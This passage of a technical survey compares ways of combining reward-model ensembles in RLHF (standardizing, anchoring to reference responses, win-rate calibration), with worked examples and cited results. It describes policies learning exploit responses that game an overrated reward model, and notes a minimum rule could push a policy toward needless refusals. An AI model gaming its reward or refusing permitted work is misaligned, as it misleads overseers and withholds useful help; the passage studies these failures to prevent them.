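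Standardizing did not clearly help the mean. The standardized mean's best checkpoints were no better than the raw sum's at any model size and were worse at the two larger sizes. One possible reason is that standardizing cancelled the weights that made some criteria count more than others. After standardizing, a yes-or-no criterion worth 0.3 points has the same scores as one worth 1 point. In single runs at 7 billion parameters, applying the weights after standardizing raised the mean's final score from 0.026 to 0.213, but this is weak evidence because final scores varied a lot between seeds. No run applied either minimum to raw scores, so the effect of standardizing on the conservative rules was not measured.

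RVPO's channels are different criteria, whereas ensemble members all estimate the same reward. An answer can be accurate but incomplete, so a low completeness score is no reason to doubt a high accuracy score. But when two ensemble members disagree about overall quality on a common scale, at least one of them is wrong. We therefore can't infer from the gains on HealthBench whether a standardized ensemble resists overoptimization. Standardizing is in one respect easier to justify for an ensemble, because estimates of the same reward should have the same mean and spread, while different criteria need not. The arithmetic still applies to ensembles, including the way standardized noise affects a minimum.

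### How standardizing amplifies noise

Montero and colleagues also tested the effect of an unreliable channel. In runs with a 3-billion-parameter model and five seeds per condition, they corrupted the judge's verdicts on one criterion and measured that criterion's share of the total weight. A value of 1 in the table means an equal share.

| Corruption of one criterion | Soft minimum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
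| None | 1.01 | 0.92 |
| Each verdict flipped with probability 25% | 1.12 | 1.70 |
| Each verdict flipped with probability 50% | 1.19 | 2.10 |
| Each pass turned into a fail with probability 25% | 1.06 | 1.17 |

At 50%, the verdicts are random, and the plain minimum gives them more than twice their equal share of the weight. The paper does not explain the increase, but standardization may be the cause. The researchers had chosen a criterion that was reliably the weakest in clean runs. If only 1 of 16 responses passes such a criterion, each of the 15 failures gets a standardized score of about −0.26, which will rarely be the lowest for that response. When the verdicts are random, about half the responses fail, and each failure gets about −1. Standardizing gives these uninformative verdicts the same spread as those on a reliable criterion, so they often set the minimum.

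The extra weight had no detectable effect on quality, as HealthBench scores stayed within 0.008 of those from uncorrupted runs. Random errors are a mild test, though, because a policy can't learn to exploit them. Errors that depend on some feature of the response are more dangerous.

This problem can be more extreme with reward models because their scores are continuous. If a member scores all the responses in a group almost equally, its scores have a tiny standard deviation, and dividing by it turns negligible differences into large ones. In the following made-up group, one member gives four responses nearly equal scores, while the other members agree with each other exactly.

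| Response | Others, raw | Indifferent member, raw | Others, standardized | Indifferent member, standardized | Standardized minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.51 | −0.45 | 1.41 | −0.45 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 0.49 | 1.34 | −1.41 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.50 | −1.34 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

The indifferent member scores response 1 above response 2 by 0.02 points, a predicted preference of 50.5%. Every other member scores response 2 highest. Ranked by its minimum raw score across members, response 2 would be within 0.01 points of first place, but it comes last once the scores are standardized.

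Studies of GRPO, which performs the same division on a single reward, show how damaging this can be. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) describes agents that received a small extra reward at each step. When this reward accounted for most of the spread in a group, standardizing cancelled its coefficient. Changing the coefficient tenfold left the largest advantages between about 7 and 9 in size, and training collapsed at every setting. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the error of the gradient estimate for a prompt. The bound is proportional to the noise in the reward divided by the reward's variance across responses, so halving the standard deviation while the noise stays the same quadruples it. In an ensemble, each member's scores are divided separately, and the minimum rule then selects the lowest result.

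Most implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation before dividing. The default in the *Dark Room* experiments was one millionth, which protects only against nearly identical scores. A constant of 0.1 would move response 2 in the example from last place to a close second. Subtracting the group mean but dividing by a standard deviation pooled over many prompts addresses the problem more directly. If a member's scores barely differ on one prompt, they then still barely differ after normalization.

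### When exploits shift the statistics

A group's mean and standard deviation depend on the responses in it, including any that exploit a member. The table shows this effect in the three-member example, where A's scores are 5 points too low and A overrates one response. It gives the scores of A, B and C after centring within the group and after full standardizing.

| Response | Centred | Minimum | Standardized | Minimum |
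|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.73, 0.80, 0.57 | −0.73 | −0.45, 1.30, 1.15 | −0.45 |
| Mediocre | −1.53, −0.10, 0.07 | −1.53 | −0.94, −0.16, 0.14 | −0.94 |
| Exploit | 2.27, −0.70, −0.63 | −0.70 | 1.39, −1.14, −1.29 | −1.29 |

With centring alone, the minimum rule still picks the exploit, scoring it −0.70 against −0.73 for the good response. Centring removes the 5-point shift, but A's overestimate of the exploit has also raised A's average. Before the shift, A's scores for the three responses averaged 1.73 and B's averaged 0.20. Subtracting these averages lowers A by 1.53 relative to B, just past the 1.5 at which the rule switches to the exploit. A larger overestimate would make this worse, because every 3 points added to A's score for the exploit lower A's centred scores for the other two responses by 1 point. The two mean-minus-spread rules pick the good response with centring alone.

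With full standardizing, the minimum rule picks the good response, whose minimum score is −0.45 against −1.29. The exploit raises A's standard deviation as well as its mean, and dividing by the larger standard deviation limits the effect of the exploit. As A's error grows, its standardized scores for the other $G-1$ responses in a group of $G$ approach $-1/\sqrt{G-1}$, which is −0.71 for 3 responses and −0.26 for 16. But these scores also become nearly identical, so A can no longer help choose between those responses.

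The two problems conflict here because dividing by a group's own standard deviation amplifies noise but also lets the good response beat the exploit. A pooled standard deviation would avoid amplifying the noise, but if it were similar for all three members, the exploit would win. A possible compromise is to centre on the group's median instead of its mean. In the example, this gives the good response a minimum of 0.00 and the exploit −0.70 without any division. None of the studies above tested this approach.

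Neither the median nor full standardizing protects the minimum rule once an exploit is common. Suppose a group of $n$ responses contains $m$ that exploit A in the same way and $h$ ordinary ones of equal quality. A scores the exploits higher, and every other member scores them lower. Standardizing cancels the size of each member's gap, leaving only the counts. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) derives the standardized values for a reward that is either 0 or 1, and the same formulas apply here. The lowest scores are

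$$\text{ordinary: } -\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{h}}, \qquad \text{exploit: } -\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\cdot\frac{h}{m}}$$

The exploit gets the higher minimum standardized score whenever $m$ is greater than $h$, whether two members or twenty score it lower, and no matter by how much. The minimum rule therefore favors whichever kind of response is more common in the sample.

A small example from Liu and colleagues shows the same effect. The first two of three responses satisfy one criterion, and the third satisfies a different one. The two sets of standardized scores are exact opposites and add up to zero, although the paper presents this as a case in which GDPO gives non-zero advantages. Taking the minimum instead of the sum would give the first two responses −0.58 each and the third −1.15, simply because two responses satisfy the first criterion and only one satisfies the second.

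In the three-member example, adding a second copy of the exploit narrows the good response's lead, with the good response scoring −0.75 and the exploit −0.94. With a third copy, the exploit scores higher, at −0.77 against −0.97. The mean of standardized scores does not have this problem, because it follows the majority of members whatever the mix of responses. The mean-minus-SD rule has the problem to a lesser degree. With five members, one of them exploitable, and $c = 1$, it switches to the exploit when exploits make up more than 87.5% of the group.

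While an exploit is rare, the standardized minimum moves the policy away from it, so the exploit may never become common. The danger is greatest for behaviors the policy already has when training begins, or learns because they accompany real improvements.

If every response in the group exploits A, group statistics hide the problem altogether. Suppose A gives three such responses 4, 5 and 6, while B and C give them −0.5, −0.6 and −0.7. If the members share a zero point, the raw minimum is highest for the first response, the mildest exploit. Subtracting each member's group mean changes A's scores to −1, 0 and 1 and the others' to 0.1, 0 and −0.1. The minimums are now −1, 0 and −0.1, which puts the mildest exploit last. The subtraction removes the effect of whatever the responses have in common, whether a member overrates it or rightly scores it low. This is useful when a member scores every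 response low because all of them are lists, since it prevents that member from setting every minimum.

### Frozen and moving statistics

Statistics from a fixed set keep such changes visible. Suppose A, B and C agree at the start, and the policy then learns a habit that raises A's scores by 3 points on every prompt. With frozen statistics and a standard deviation of 1 for each member, the standard deviation across members rises from 0 to 1.41. The minimum then comes from B or C, as intended when A has become unreliable. With batch statistics, A's mean also rises by 3 points, so subtracting it cancels the increase. The members appear to agree again, and A regains its influence over the minimum.

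Updating the statistics during training also changes the objective. If the spread of every member's raw scores doubles, standardizing halves the reward for the same raw-score improvement, which has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient.

Frozen statistics become outdated because they describe only the responses in the fixed set, and the policy soon writes responses that score much higher. Two members with the same standard deviation on the fixed set may score these new responses very differently. If one member's scores level off while the other's keep rising, the first member will set nearly every minimum, and nothing in the fixed set would have shown this in advance.

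Updating the statistics from time to time, as in the 2018 Atari experiments, is a compromise. But those researchers also retrained the reward model while the agent learned, so its scores for the same clips changed. In most ensemble experiments with language models, the members stay fixed while the policy changes. Recomputing the statistics on an unchanged set would then give the same values, and adding the policy's latest responses to the set would bring back the problem of statistics that change as the policy does.

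One can train with group statistics and keep frozen ones for monitoring. The monitoring plot shows each member's average score at each step, standardized with that member's frozen mean and standard deviation. If one member's line rises well above the others, the policy may be exploiting that member, even if the group-standardized scores look normal.

Another option is to sample several responses to each training prompt from the policy before reinforcement learning, and to compute each member's mean score for that prompt from them. This removes per-prompt offsets and keeps the zero point fixed as the policy changes. It requires an extra set of responses for every prompt, but these need to be generated and scored only once.

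## Measuring each member against a reference response

Because preference training determines only score differences, some researchers conclude that only differences can be compared across members. They use *anchoring*, which means choosing a reference response for each prompt and subtracting each member's score for it from that member's scores for other responses. The subtracted value can also be the member's average score over several responses, such as samples from the policy before reinforcement learning.

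### A robot that plans for the worst case

The need for a reference point came up in robot planning before anyone built ensembles of language reward models. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that treats its programmed reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. In their simulated grid world, the designer has only dirt, grass and a target in mind, but the robot later encounters lava. Many reward functions would have produced the same behaviour on the designer's maps, including some that penalize lava heavily. The robot therefore samples a set of these functions and chooses the route whose lowest reward across the set is highest. This is the minimum rule, with the sampled reward functions as members.

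Each sampled function has a list of weights $w_i$, and a route with features $\phi$ (the terrain it crosses, for example) earns $w_i\cdot\phi$. Adding a constant $\phi_0$ to the features of every route shifts each member's rewards by a different offset, $w_i\cdot\phi_0$. The appendix points out that this doesn't change which route has the highest average reward, but can change which has the highest minimum. For example, if the features are defined so that the second of two actions earns zero under every sampled function, a robot maximizing the minimum will choose the second action unless the first earns more under every function. The appendix concludes that "Rewards need a reference point" and compares three.

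| Value subtracted from each member's reward | What the robot defaults to |
|---|---|
| Reward of the initial state | Staying where it is when the members disagree strongly |
| Reward of the average features seen in the training environment | Imitating what it would have done there |
| $\log Z_i = \log\int \exp(w_i\cdot\phi(\xi))\,d\xi$, taken over all routes $\xi$ | Routes that compare well with the alternatives under every member |

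The average training features worked best in a preliminary comparison. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between their training and test maps, and expect the right choice of reference to depend on the situation.

All three have counterparts for language models. The initial state corresponds to a canned refusal, the training features to a typical response from the starting policy, and $\log Z_i$ to the normalizing constant in the exact solution for the optimal policy. The third needs care because it gives high scores exponentially more weight. In the three-member example, suppose the starting policy writes the three responses equally often and $\beta = 1$. A's overestimate of the exploit raises A's $\log Z$ so much that the minimum rule picks the exploit, which scores −0.89 against −1.97 for the good response. If the exploit makes up only 1% of samples and the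 other two responses split the rest equally, the rule picks the good response, which scores 0.09 against −1.14 for the exploit.

### The worst-case gain

With a single reference response $y_{\text{ref}}$, member $i$'s anchored score is

$$A_i(x,y) = R_i(x,y) - R_i(x,y_{\text{ref}}) = b_i\,\big[u_i(x,y) - u_i(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

The offset $C_i(x)$ appears in both scores and cancels exactly, whether it is global or per-prompt. The scale $b_i$ remains.

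Anchoring also makes the minimum easier to interpret. Under the Bradley-Terry model, $A_i$ is member $i$'s estimate of the log odds that a person prefers the response to the reference, and $\min_i A_i$ is the lowest of these estimates. If the minimum is 0.5, every member predicts that the response would win at least 62% of comparisons with the reference. If it is negative, at least one member scores the response below the reference.

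Here is the three-member example again, with A's scores still 5 points too low and the mediocre response as the reference.

| Response | Gains according to A, B, C | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8, 0.9, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mediocre | 0.0, 0.0, 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Exploit | 3.8, −0.6, −0.7 | −0.7 |

The minimum rule and both mean-minus-spread rules pick the good response. A's overestimate of the exploit affects a group mean, but it affects the reference value only if the exploit is among the references.

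### Levelling off above the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, combined anchoring with a curve. Their transformed reward is

$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

The log-sigmoid reward follows from defining a response as "good" if a person would prefer it to the reference. The log-sigmoid of the anchored score is then the log probability that the response is good. With this reward, the optimal policy is proportional to the starting policy times a power of that probability, where the KL coefficient sets the exponent. The log-sigmoid requires an anchor even with one reward model, because an arbitrary $C(x)$ would otherwise determine where the curve bends.

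The transformed reward is nearly a straight line below the reference and levels off toward zero above it. Raising a response from 4 points below the reference to level with it adds 3.3 to the transformed reward, while another 4 points adds only 0.7. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two responses that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, optimizing the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response over the first by 10, while optimizing the transformed reward multiplies them by 1.01. The smaller shift is safer because a reward model probably cannot distinguish two such responses reliably.

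The reference should be good but attainable. For harmlessness, the researchers used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the starting policy and used the estimated 85th percentile of the scores. When they combined the two rewards, they lowered the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile for reinforcement learning and to the median for best-of-n.

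To combine rewards for several properties, they add the transformed values. If people judge each property independently, the sum is the log probability that the response is good on every property. Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. The raw rewards add up to the same total for both responses, but the transformed sum favours the balanced one, which has an 81% chance of being good on both properties, compared with 45% for the other.

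The experiments used a small PaLM 2 policy and two 220-million-parameter reward models, one for each property. Policies trained on a transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw reward at every KL distance from the starting policy. This held for both evaluators, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences and a prompted PaLM 2 model. The transformed reward also led to fewer answers in list format and fewer that only told the user to consult a professional. When the two properties were combined, the sum of transformed rewards beat the best weighted sum of raw rewards in both best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

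Anchoring alone did not change performance, and the log-sigmoid without a per-prompt reference made it worse. An offset does not change the optimal policy with a single reward model, so the first result is not evidence against anchoring an ensemble. The researchers did not test taking the minimum across ensemble members.

### The curve under conservative rules

An increasing function that all members share does not change how the minimum ranks responses, so best-of-n with the minimum rule selects the same response with or without the log-sigmoid. Only the anchor affects the choice. In reinforcement learning, the curve does change how hard the policy pursues a gain. The optimal policy becomes proportional to

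$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;\sigma\big(\min_i A_i\big)^{1/\beta}$$

The sigmoid is 0.5 for the reference response and never exceeds 1, so training can raise the odds of any response over the reference by a factor of at most $2^{1/\beta}$, which is 1,024 for $\beta = 0.1$. Without the sigmoid, this factor has no limit.

The mean-minus-spread rules change more, because the log-sigmoid shrinks differences between members' scores when they all place a response well above the reference. If three members give gains of 3, 5 and 7, their standard deviation is 1.63 before the log-sigmoid and 0.02 after it. For gains of −3, −5 and −7, it falls only from 1.63 to 1.61. The rules therefore still penalize disagreement about whether a response beats the reference, but barely penalize disagreement about by how much. This weaker penalty is less dangerous than it sounds, because the policy also benefits little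 from raising a member's score further in that region.

One can also apply the transformed sum directly to an ensemble, but its usual interpretation no longer holds, because members that estimate the same preference do not make independent judgements. If five members all predict a 90% win rate, for example, the product is 59%. The sum still gives more weight to members that score the response low. If member $i$'s score rises slightly, the sum grows at the rate $1-\sigma(A_i)$, which is the member's predicted probability that the response loses to the reference. For the exploit in the example, this gives A a weight of 0.02 and B and C about 0.65 each. The sums are −1.19 for the good response, −2.08 for the mediocre one and −2.16 for the exploit, whereas the mean of the anchored scores still ranks the exploit first.

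### An ensemble without reward models

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a policy on preference pairs without first fitting a reward model. It treats $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ as the reward, which differs from an explicit reward only by a per-prompt constant. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, built an ensemble of such policies. They split the preference data into disjoint subsets, train one policy $\pi_i$ on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss, and combine the policies through

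$$r^-(x,y) = \beta\,\min_i\Big[\log\frac{\pi_i(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \zeta_i(x)\Big]$$

Here $\zeta_i(x)$ is member $i$'s average log ratio over the responses to the same prompt in the *other* members' data, which serve as the reference responses. The paper defines the true reward to average zero over the data's responses to each prompt, so subtracting $\zeta_i$ gives each member roughly the same zero point.

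The proof first shows that, with high probability, the ensemble's estimate of a response's lead over the data is no higher than the true lead. The estimate subtracts the highest member score for one response from the lowest member score for another, and this difference cannot exceed the lead that any single member gives. Since $\zeta_i$ cancels within each member's lead, this step would work with any per-prompt constants.

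The usefulness of the estimate depends on the members' zero points. Suppose two members both score one response 2 points above another, but their zeros are 5 points apart, so the first gives scores of 3 and 1 and the second gives −2 and −4. The lowest score for the better response minus the highest for the worse one is −3, which is a valid but useless lower bound on a lead of 2. The final guarantee weakens as the estimate falls further below the truth, so a good anchor is needed to keep the guarantee informative.

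With enough members, the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{C^*\,e^{R_{\max}}\,|\mathcal X|\,|\mathcal A|^2\,\log(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)$$

$J$ is the true reward minus the KL penalty, $\pi_{\text{out}}$ is the combined policy, and $\pi^*$ is any policy to compare it with. $N$ is the number of comparisons, $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of prompts and possible responses, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. $\tilde O$ hides logarithmic and other minor factors. The key quantity, $C^*$, is large when $\pi^*$ often produces responses that are rare in the data. The combined policy can therefore perform nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, whereas the corresponding guarantee for ordinary DPO requires the data to cover every policy.

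The theorem applies only to a finite table of prompts and responses, with no generalization between them. It requires $\tfrac{7}{2}\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal A|^2/\delta)$ members, which is 48 for 100 prompts, 20 responses and 95% confidence, while the language-model experiments used two to four members.

Those experiments also left out the anchor. For speed, the main version works one token at a time. It takes the lowest probability any member gives each possible next token and rescales the results to sum to one. In automated comparisons with the starting policy, it won 76.1% of the time with a Llama model and 87.2% with a Mistral model, while the better of two competing methods won 70.7% and 82.8%. Ordinary DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined, but the ensemble's win rate held steady once it had enough members. The results are encouraging for taking a minimum over members, but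 give no evidence about $\zeta_i$.

In practice, $\zeta_i$ would be hard to compute. The dataset in the experiments has one pair of responses per prompt, so after a disjoint split the other subsets usually contain no responses to a given member's prompts, and no subset contains responses to a new user's prompt. Leaving out each member's own data also gives the members different references, which makes their zero points differ, as the squared-sum penalty does when members train on different pairs. Sampling fresh responses and scoring the same ones with every member would solve both problems.

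### References inside an uncertainty penalty

The closest thing to a direct test of anchoring comes from a method with only one reward model. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, keep the network's representations $z(x,y)$ fixed and consider a whole region of plausible scoring weights $w$ around the trained ones, $\hat w$. Every point in the region is in effect a member. Their method, AdvPO, maximizes

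$$\min_{w}\;\Big\{\mathbb E\big[w\cdot z(x,y)\big] - \mathbb E\big[w\cdot z(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big]\Big\} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

where the policy writes $y$. The adversary chooses one set of weights for the policy as a whole, not a separate one for each response, which makes the method less pessimistic than a penalty on each sample.

Let $g$ be the policy's average representation minus that of the references. If the region is an ellipsoid of size $b$, whose shape depends on a matrix $M$ computed from the preference data, the minimum has an exact solution:

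$$\hat w\cdot g \;-\; b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

This has the same form as a mean-minus-SD score, but the spread is measured for the *difference* between the policy and the references. If the policy's average representation matches the references', $g$ and the penalty are both zero. The subtraction also cancels any part of the representation that the policy's responses and the references share because they answer the same prompts. This is exactly the part whose weights preference training leaves undetermined.

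Zhang and colleagues argue that the references prevent excessive pessimism as long as their true reward is positive on average. This condition depends on where zero reward is set, which preferences do not determine, so the condition makes more sense as informal advice to use reasonably good references.

They compared AdvPO with several alternatives, using 7-billion-parameter models. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and three people decided the cases in which its verdicts conflicted or it declared a tie. The table shows how often AdvPO won, tied and lost.

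| Opponent | Assistant dialogue (200 prompts) | Reddit summaries (100 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |
| PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |

References made a large difference in summarization. In dialogue, the 6-point margin was only about one standard error. The researchers suggest that the summarization references were better, while the dialogue references varied in quality.

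Subtracting the reference response's reward from a single fixed reward should leave the optimal policy unchanged, but AdvPO's margin over PPO in summarization fell from 57 points to 16 when PPO also used references. The references seem to have helped PPO too, perhaps by making its updates less noisy. If so, part of their benefit to AdvPO may be unrelated to the worst case.

### Win rates in place of scores

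A more radical option discards the score and keeps only how often a response beats the references. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *InfAlign*, define the *calibrated reward* as

$$\mathcal C_r(x,y) = P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big] + \tfrac12\,P_{z\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big]$$

which is the response's win rate against samples from the reference policy, according to the reward model. It is nearly the same as the percentile of the response's score among those samples.

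Applying an increasing function to a member's scores does not change how it ranks responses, so the calibrated reward does not depend on the member's offset, scale or curvature, even if these vary by prompt. If ties are negligible, each member's calibrated rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 on the reference policy's own responses. A minimum of 0.8 across members then means that every member ranks the response above at least 80% of the reference policy's responses.

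Balashankar and colleagues applied calibration to single reward models, not ensembles. They proved that maximizing the calibrated reward minus a KL penalty also maximizes the win rate against the reference policy minus the same penalty. In their experiments, calibration alone matched the best existing methods on ordinary win rate, did better on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and reduced exploitation of the reward model.

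In practice, one estimates the win rate from a finite number of reference samples, so it saturates at 1 for any response that beats them all, no matter how far ahead the response is. If a member's scores are continuous and one chooses the response it scores highest among $n$ from the reference policy, that response beats all $K$ reference samples under the same member with probability $n/(n+K)$. With 64 of each, this happens half the time. Once the policy's responses beat every reference sample according to every member, the minimum win rate across members is always 1 and the spread is always zero, so neither can guide further training.

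Calibrated scores stop rising once a response beats the best reference. This might be sensible, since the scores of members trained on the same preferences differ most on extreme responses. But calibration also hides those differences. If one member scores a response just above the best reference and another scores it 10 points above, both calibrated scores are 1.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) takes a middle course with a single reward model. It averages the predicted probability of beating each of $M$ references:

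$$\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}}^{m})\big)$$

This also cancels offsets and levels off at 1, but gradually. A response 1 point above all the references gets 0.73, and one 4 points above gets 0.98. The result depends on how far the response scores above or below each reference, so a member's scale still affects it, whereas counting wins removes that effect.

### What the reference adds to the decision

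Anchoring replaces an arbitrary offset with the member's error on the reference. With equal scales, write a member's score as a common part $q$, an offset and an individual error $e_i$, as before. The anchored score is

$$A_i(x,y) = q(x,y) - q(x,y_{\text{ref}}) + e_i(x,y) - e_i(x,y_{\text{ref}})$$

The last term is the same for every response to the prompt, so it acts as a new offset. If a member scores the reference 1 point too high, every other response's gain over the reference will be 1 point too low. Averaging over $m$ references divides the variance of this term by $m$ when the errors are independent.

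If two members have normally distributed errors of equal size, the same member would bind for two given responses 50% of the time without offsets, 67% with a single reference, and 52% with the average of 16 references. Each member needs to score the references only once per training prompt, so using a dozen or more should usually be practical. But averaging doesn't remove errors that the references share. If they are all ordinary prose and member A underrates prose, A's gains for lists will be too high however many references there are.

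The choice of reference can also change which response wins even when no member makes an error. Suppose two members score one response 3 and 1, and a second response 1.5 and 2. If both members score the reference 0, the minimums after subtracting the reference scores are 1 and 1.5, so the second response wins. If they score the reference 2 and 0, the minimums are 1 and −0.5, so the first response wins.

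If the policy can write the reference, the effect is stronger. Every member gives the reference a gain of zero, so under the minimum rule another response can beat it only if every member scores that response higher. With the exploit as the reference in the three-member example, the exploit scores 0, the good response −3.0 and the mediocre one −3.8. Using a canned refusal as the reference could cause a similar problem in an ensemble that scores overall quality. If, for every available answer to a prompt, at least one member scores that answer below the refusal, the minimum rule would favour refusing, much as the robot stays where it is when its reward functions disagree.

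Several ordinary responses from the starting policy are therefore a safer choice, provided that every member scores the same ones and someone has checked them for known exploits. These references match the members' zero points but not their scales, so the gap between the members' scores grows as the policy improves on the references. If two members have scales of 0.8 and 1.2 and otherwise agree, a response 1 point better than the references gets gains of 0.8 and 1.2, a gap of 0.4, while one 10 points better gets 8 and 12, a gap of 4.

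## Whether a member's scale carries information

Anchoring removes the members' offsets but keeps their scales, whereas standardizing gives every member the same spread. Which is better depends on why one member's score differences are smaller than another's. If that member has less evidence about which response people prefer, equalizing the scales discards information. If its training just stopped earlier, the small scale carries no information and is worth correcting.

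### Small differences as honest uncertainty

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a score difference is the log odds of a preference. Suppose member A scores response 1 higher by 2 points, which means it predicts an 88% chance that a person prefers response 1. Member B scores response 2 higher by 0.4 points, which means it predicts a 60% chance that a person prefers response 2. If both members are *calibrated*, meaning that their predicted probabilities match how often people choose each response, and their evidence is independent, the correct way to combine their predictions is to add the log odds. The total is 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 in favour of response 1, or a probability of 83%.

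Suppose member A scores one response higher by 2, and member B scores the other higher by 0.4. If reward differences are log-odds and the members' evidence is independent, the net difference is 1.6, which gives an 83% probability that A's preferred response is better. But if 2 and 0.4 are typical differences for the two members, standardizing makes them equal in size and they cancel. Members trained on the same data don't have independent evidence, so 83% is too high, but B's 60% prediction is barely better than a guess and still shouldn't cancel A's 88% prediction.

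Theory supports reading scores this way. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that statisticians have long known that maximum likelihood recovers the true parameters when choices follow the Bradley-Terry model. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) proves a version for neural networks. If the true reward is smooth and training gets close to the best fit, the learned score differences converge to the true ones as the number of comparisons grows.

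Their error bound divides the error in the predicted probability $p$ by $p(1-p)$, so an error of one percentage point shifts the score difference by 0.04 when $p$ is 50%, but by about 0.5 when it is 98%. Preference data therefore determine the scale well for close pairs but badly for lopsided ones, and optimization favors responses that score far above the alternatives.

Keeping the scale also causes a problem under the minimum rule when a member has learned nothing and gives every response to a prompt the same score. Such a member is trivially calibrated, since it always predicts 50%, and it does not change the ranking under the mean. But its anchored score is always zero, so the minimum can never exceed zero, and the responses that all the other members place above the reference tie at zero. Anyone who keeps the members' scales should therefore drop weak members before taking a minimum.

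### The unit is the annotators' noise

Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry model by assuming that every response has a fixed utility, that annotators misjudge it, and that the differences between their errors follow a logistic distribution. The size of those errors sets the unit of the scores. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates noisier annotators by dividing every difference in quality by 2, so a pair they had labelled correctly 90% of the time is labelled correctly only 75% of the time. A reward model fitted to the noisier choices would learn score differences half as large, even if it had enough data to rank responses equally well.

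Two members can therefore each be calibrated for their own annotators and still have different units. A reward difference of 1 represents a larger gap in quality for the member with careless annotators than for the other member.

### What a guarantee about ranking provides

Sun and colleagues argue that optimization doesn't need accurate probabilities. They call a reward model *order-consistent* if it ranks responses in the same order as the true reward does, so any increasing function of the true reward qualifies.

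They then ask what agreement with fallible annotators implies about agreement with the true order. Let $\xi$ be the probability that an annotator picks the better response, which rises with the gap in quality. Suppose a model agrees with the annotators on at least a fraction $1-\delta\epsilon$ of comparisons, with $\delta<1$ and $\epsilon<0.15$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the gaps, the model's agreement with the true order at a given gap is then at least

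$$(1-\epsilon)\,\xi^2 + \epsilon\,(1-\xi)^2$$

If the annotators are also highly reliable on all but a fraction $\kappa$ of comparisons, overall agreement with the true order is at least $1-4\epsilon-\kappa-\delta$.

These conditions require at least 85% agreement with the annotators, but most of the reward models discussed so far reach 70% to 80%. With $\epsilon=\delta=0.05$, a model has to match the annotators on 99.75% of comparisons, and the theorem then guarantees no more than 75% agreement with the truth. The theorem supports ranking accuracy as a training goal but offers no assurance about the reward models people actually use.

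Even a much stronger theorem of this kind would not supply a common unit. Suppose member A scores two responses 3 and 1, and member B scores them 1.5 and 2. The minimums are 1.5 and 1, so the first response wins. Multiplying B's scores by 0.2 doesn't change its ranking or accuracy, but the minimums become 0.3 and 0.4, so the second response wins. Order consistency allows a different increasing function for each member. A rule that must give the same answer for all such functions can't use the size of any difference, and in that situation Arrow's theorem leaves only rules that follow a single member.

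Sun and colleagues' claim that an increasing transformation "won't affect optimization results" is correct for best-of-n with one reward model, but not for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. There, a larger scale has the same effect as a smaller penalty.

### How training inflates the scale

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression has a well-known weakness. Suppose a model already ranks all $n$ training pairs correctly, with differences $d_j>0$, and multiply every score by $a$. The loss becomes

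$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log\big(1+e^{-a d_j}\big)$$

which keeps falling toward zero as $a$ grows and never reaches a minimum. A large network can often reach this state by memorizing its training pairs.

The growth is slow but unbounded. If gradient descent could move one pair's difference $d$ freely, $d$ would rise at the rate $1-\sigma(d)$, which is about $e^{-d}$ once $d$ is large, so $d$ would be roughly $\log t$ after training time $t$. Training ten times as long adds about 2.3 to the difference and multiplies the predicted odds by ten, even though the ranking was already correct. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes convergence toward a probability of 1 as a common failure of Bradley-Terry reward models and adds a regularizer that keeps the optimal difference finite. Hong and colleagues' finding that the hidden states of preferred and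 rejected responses move apart during training is consistent with this.

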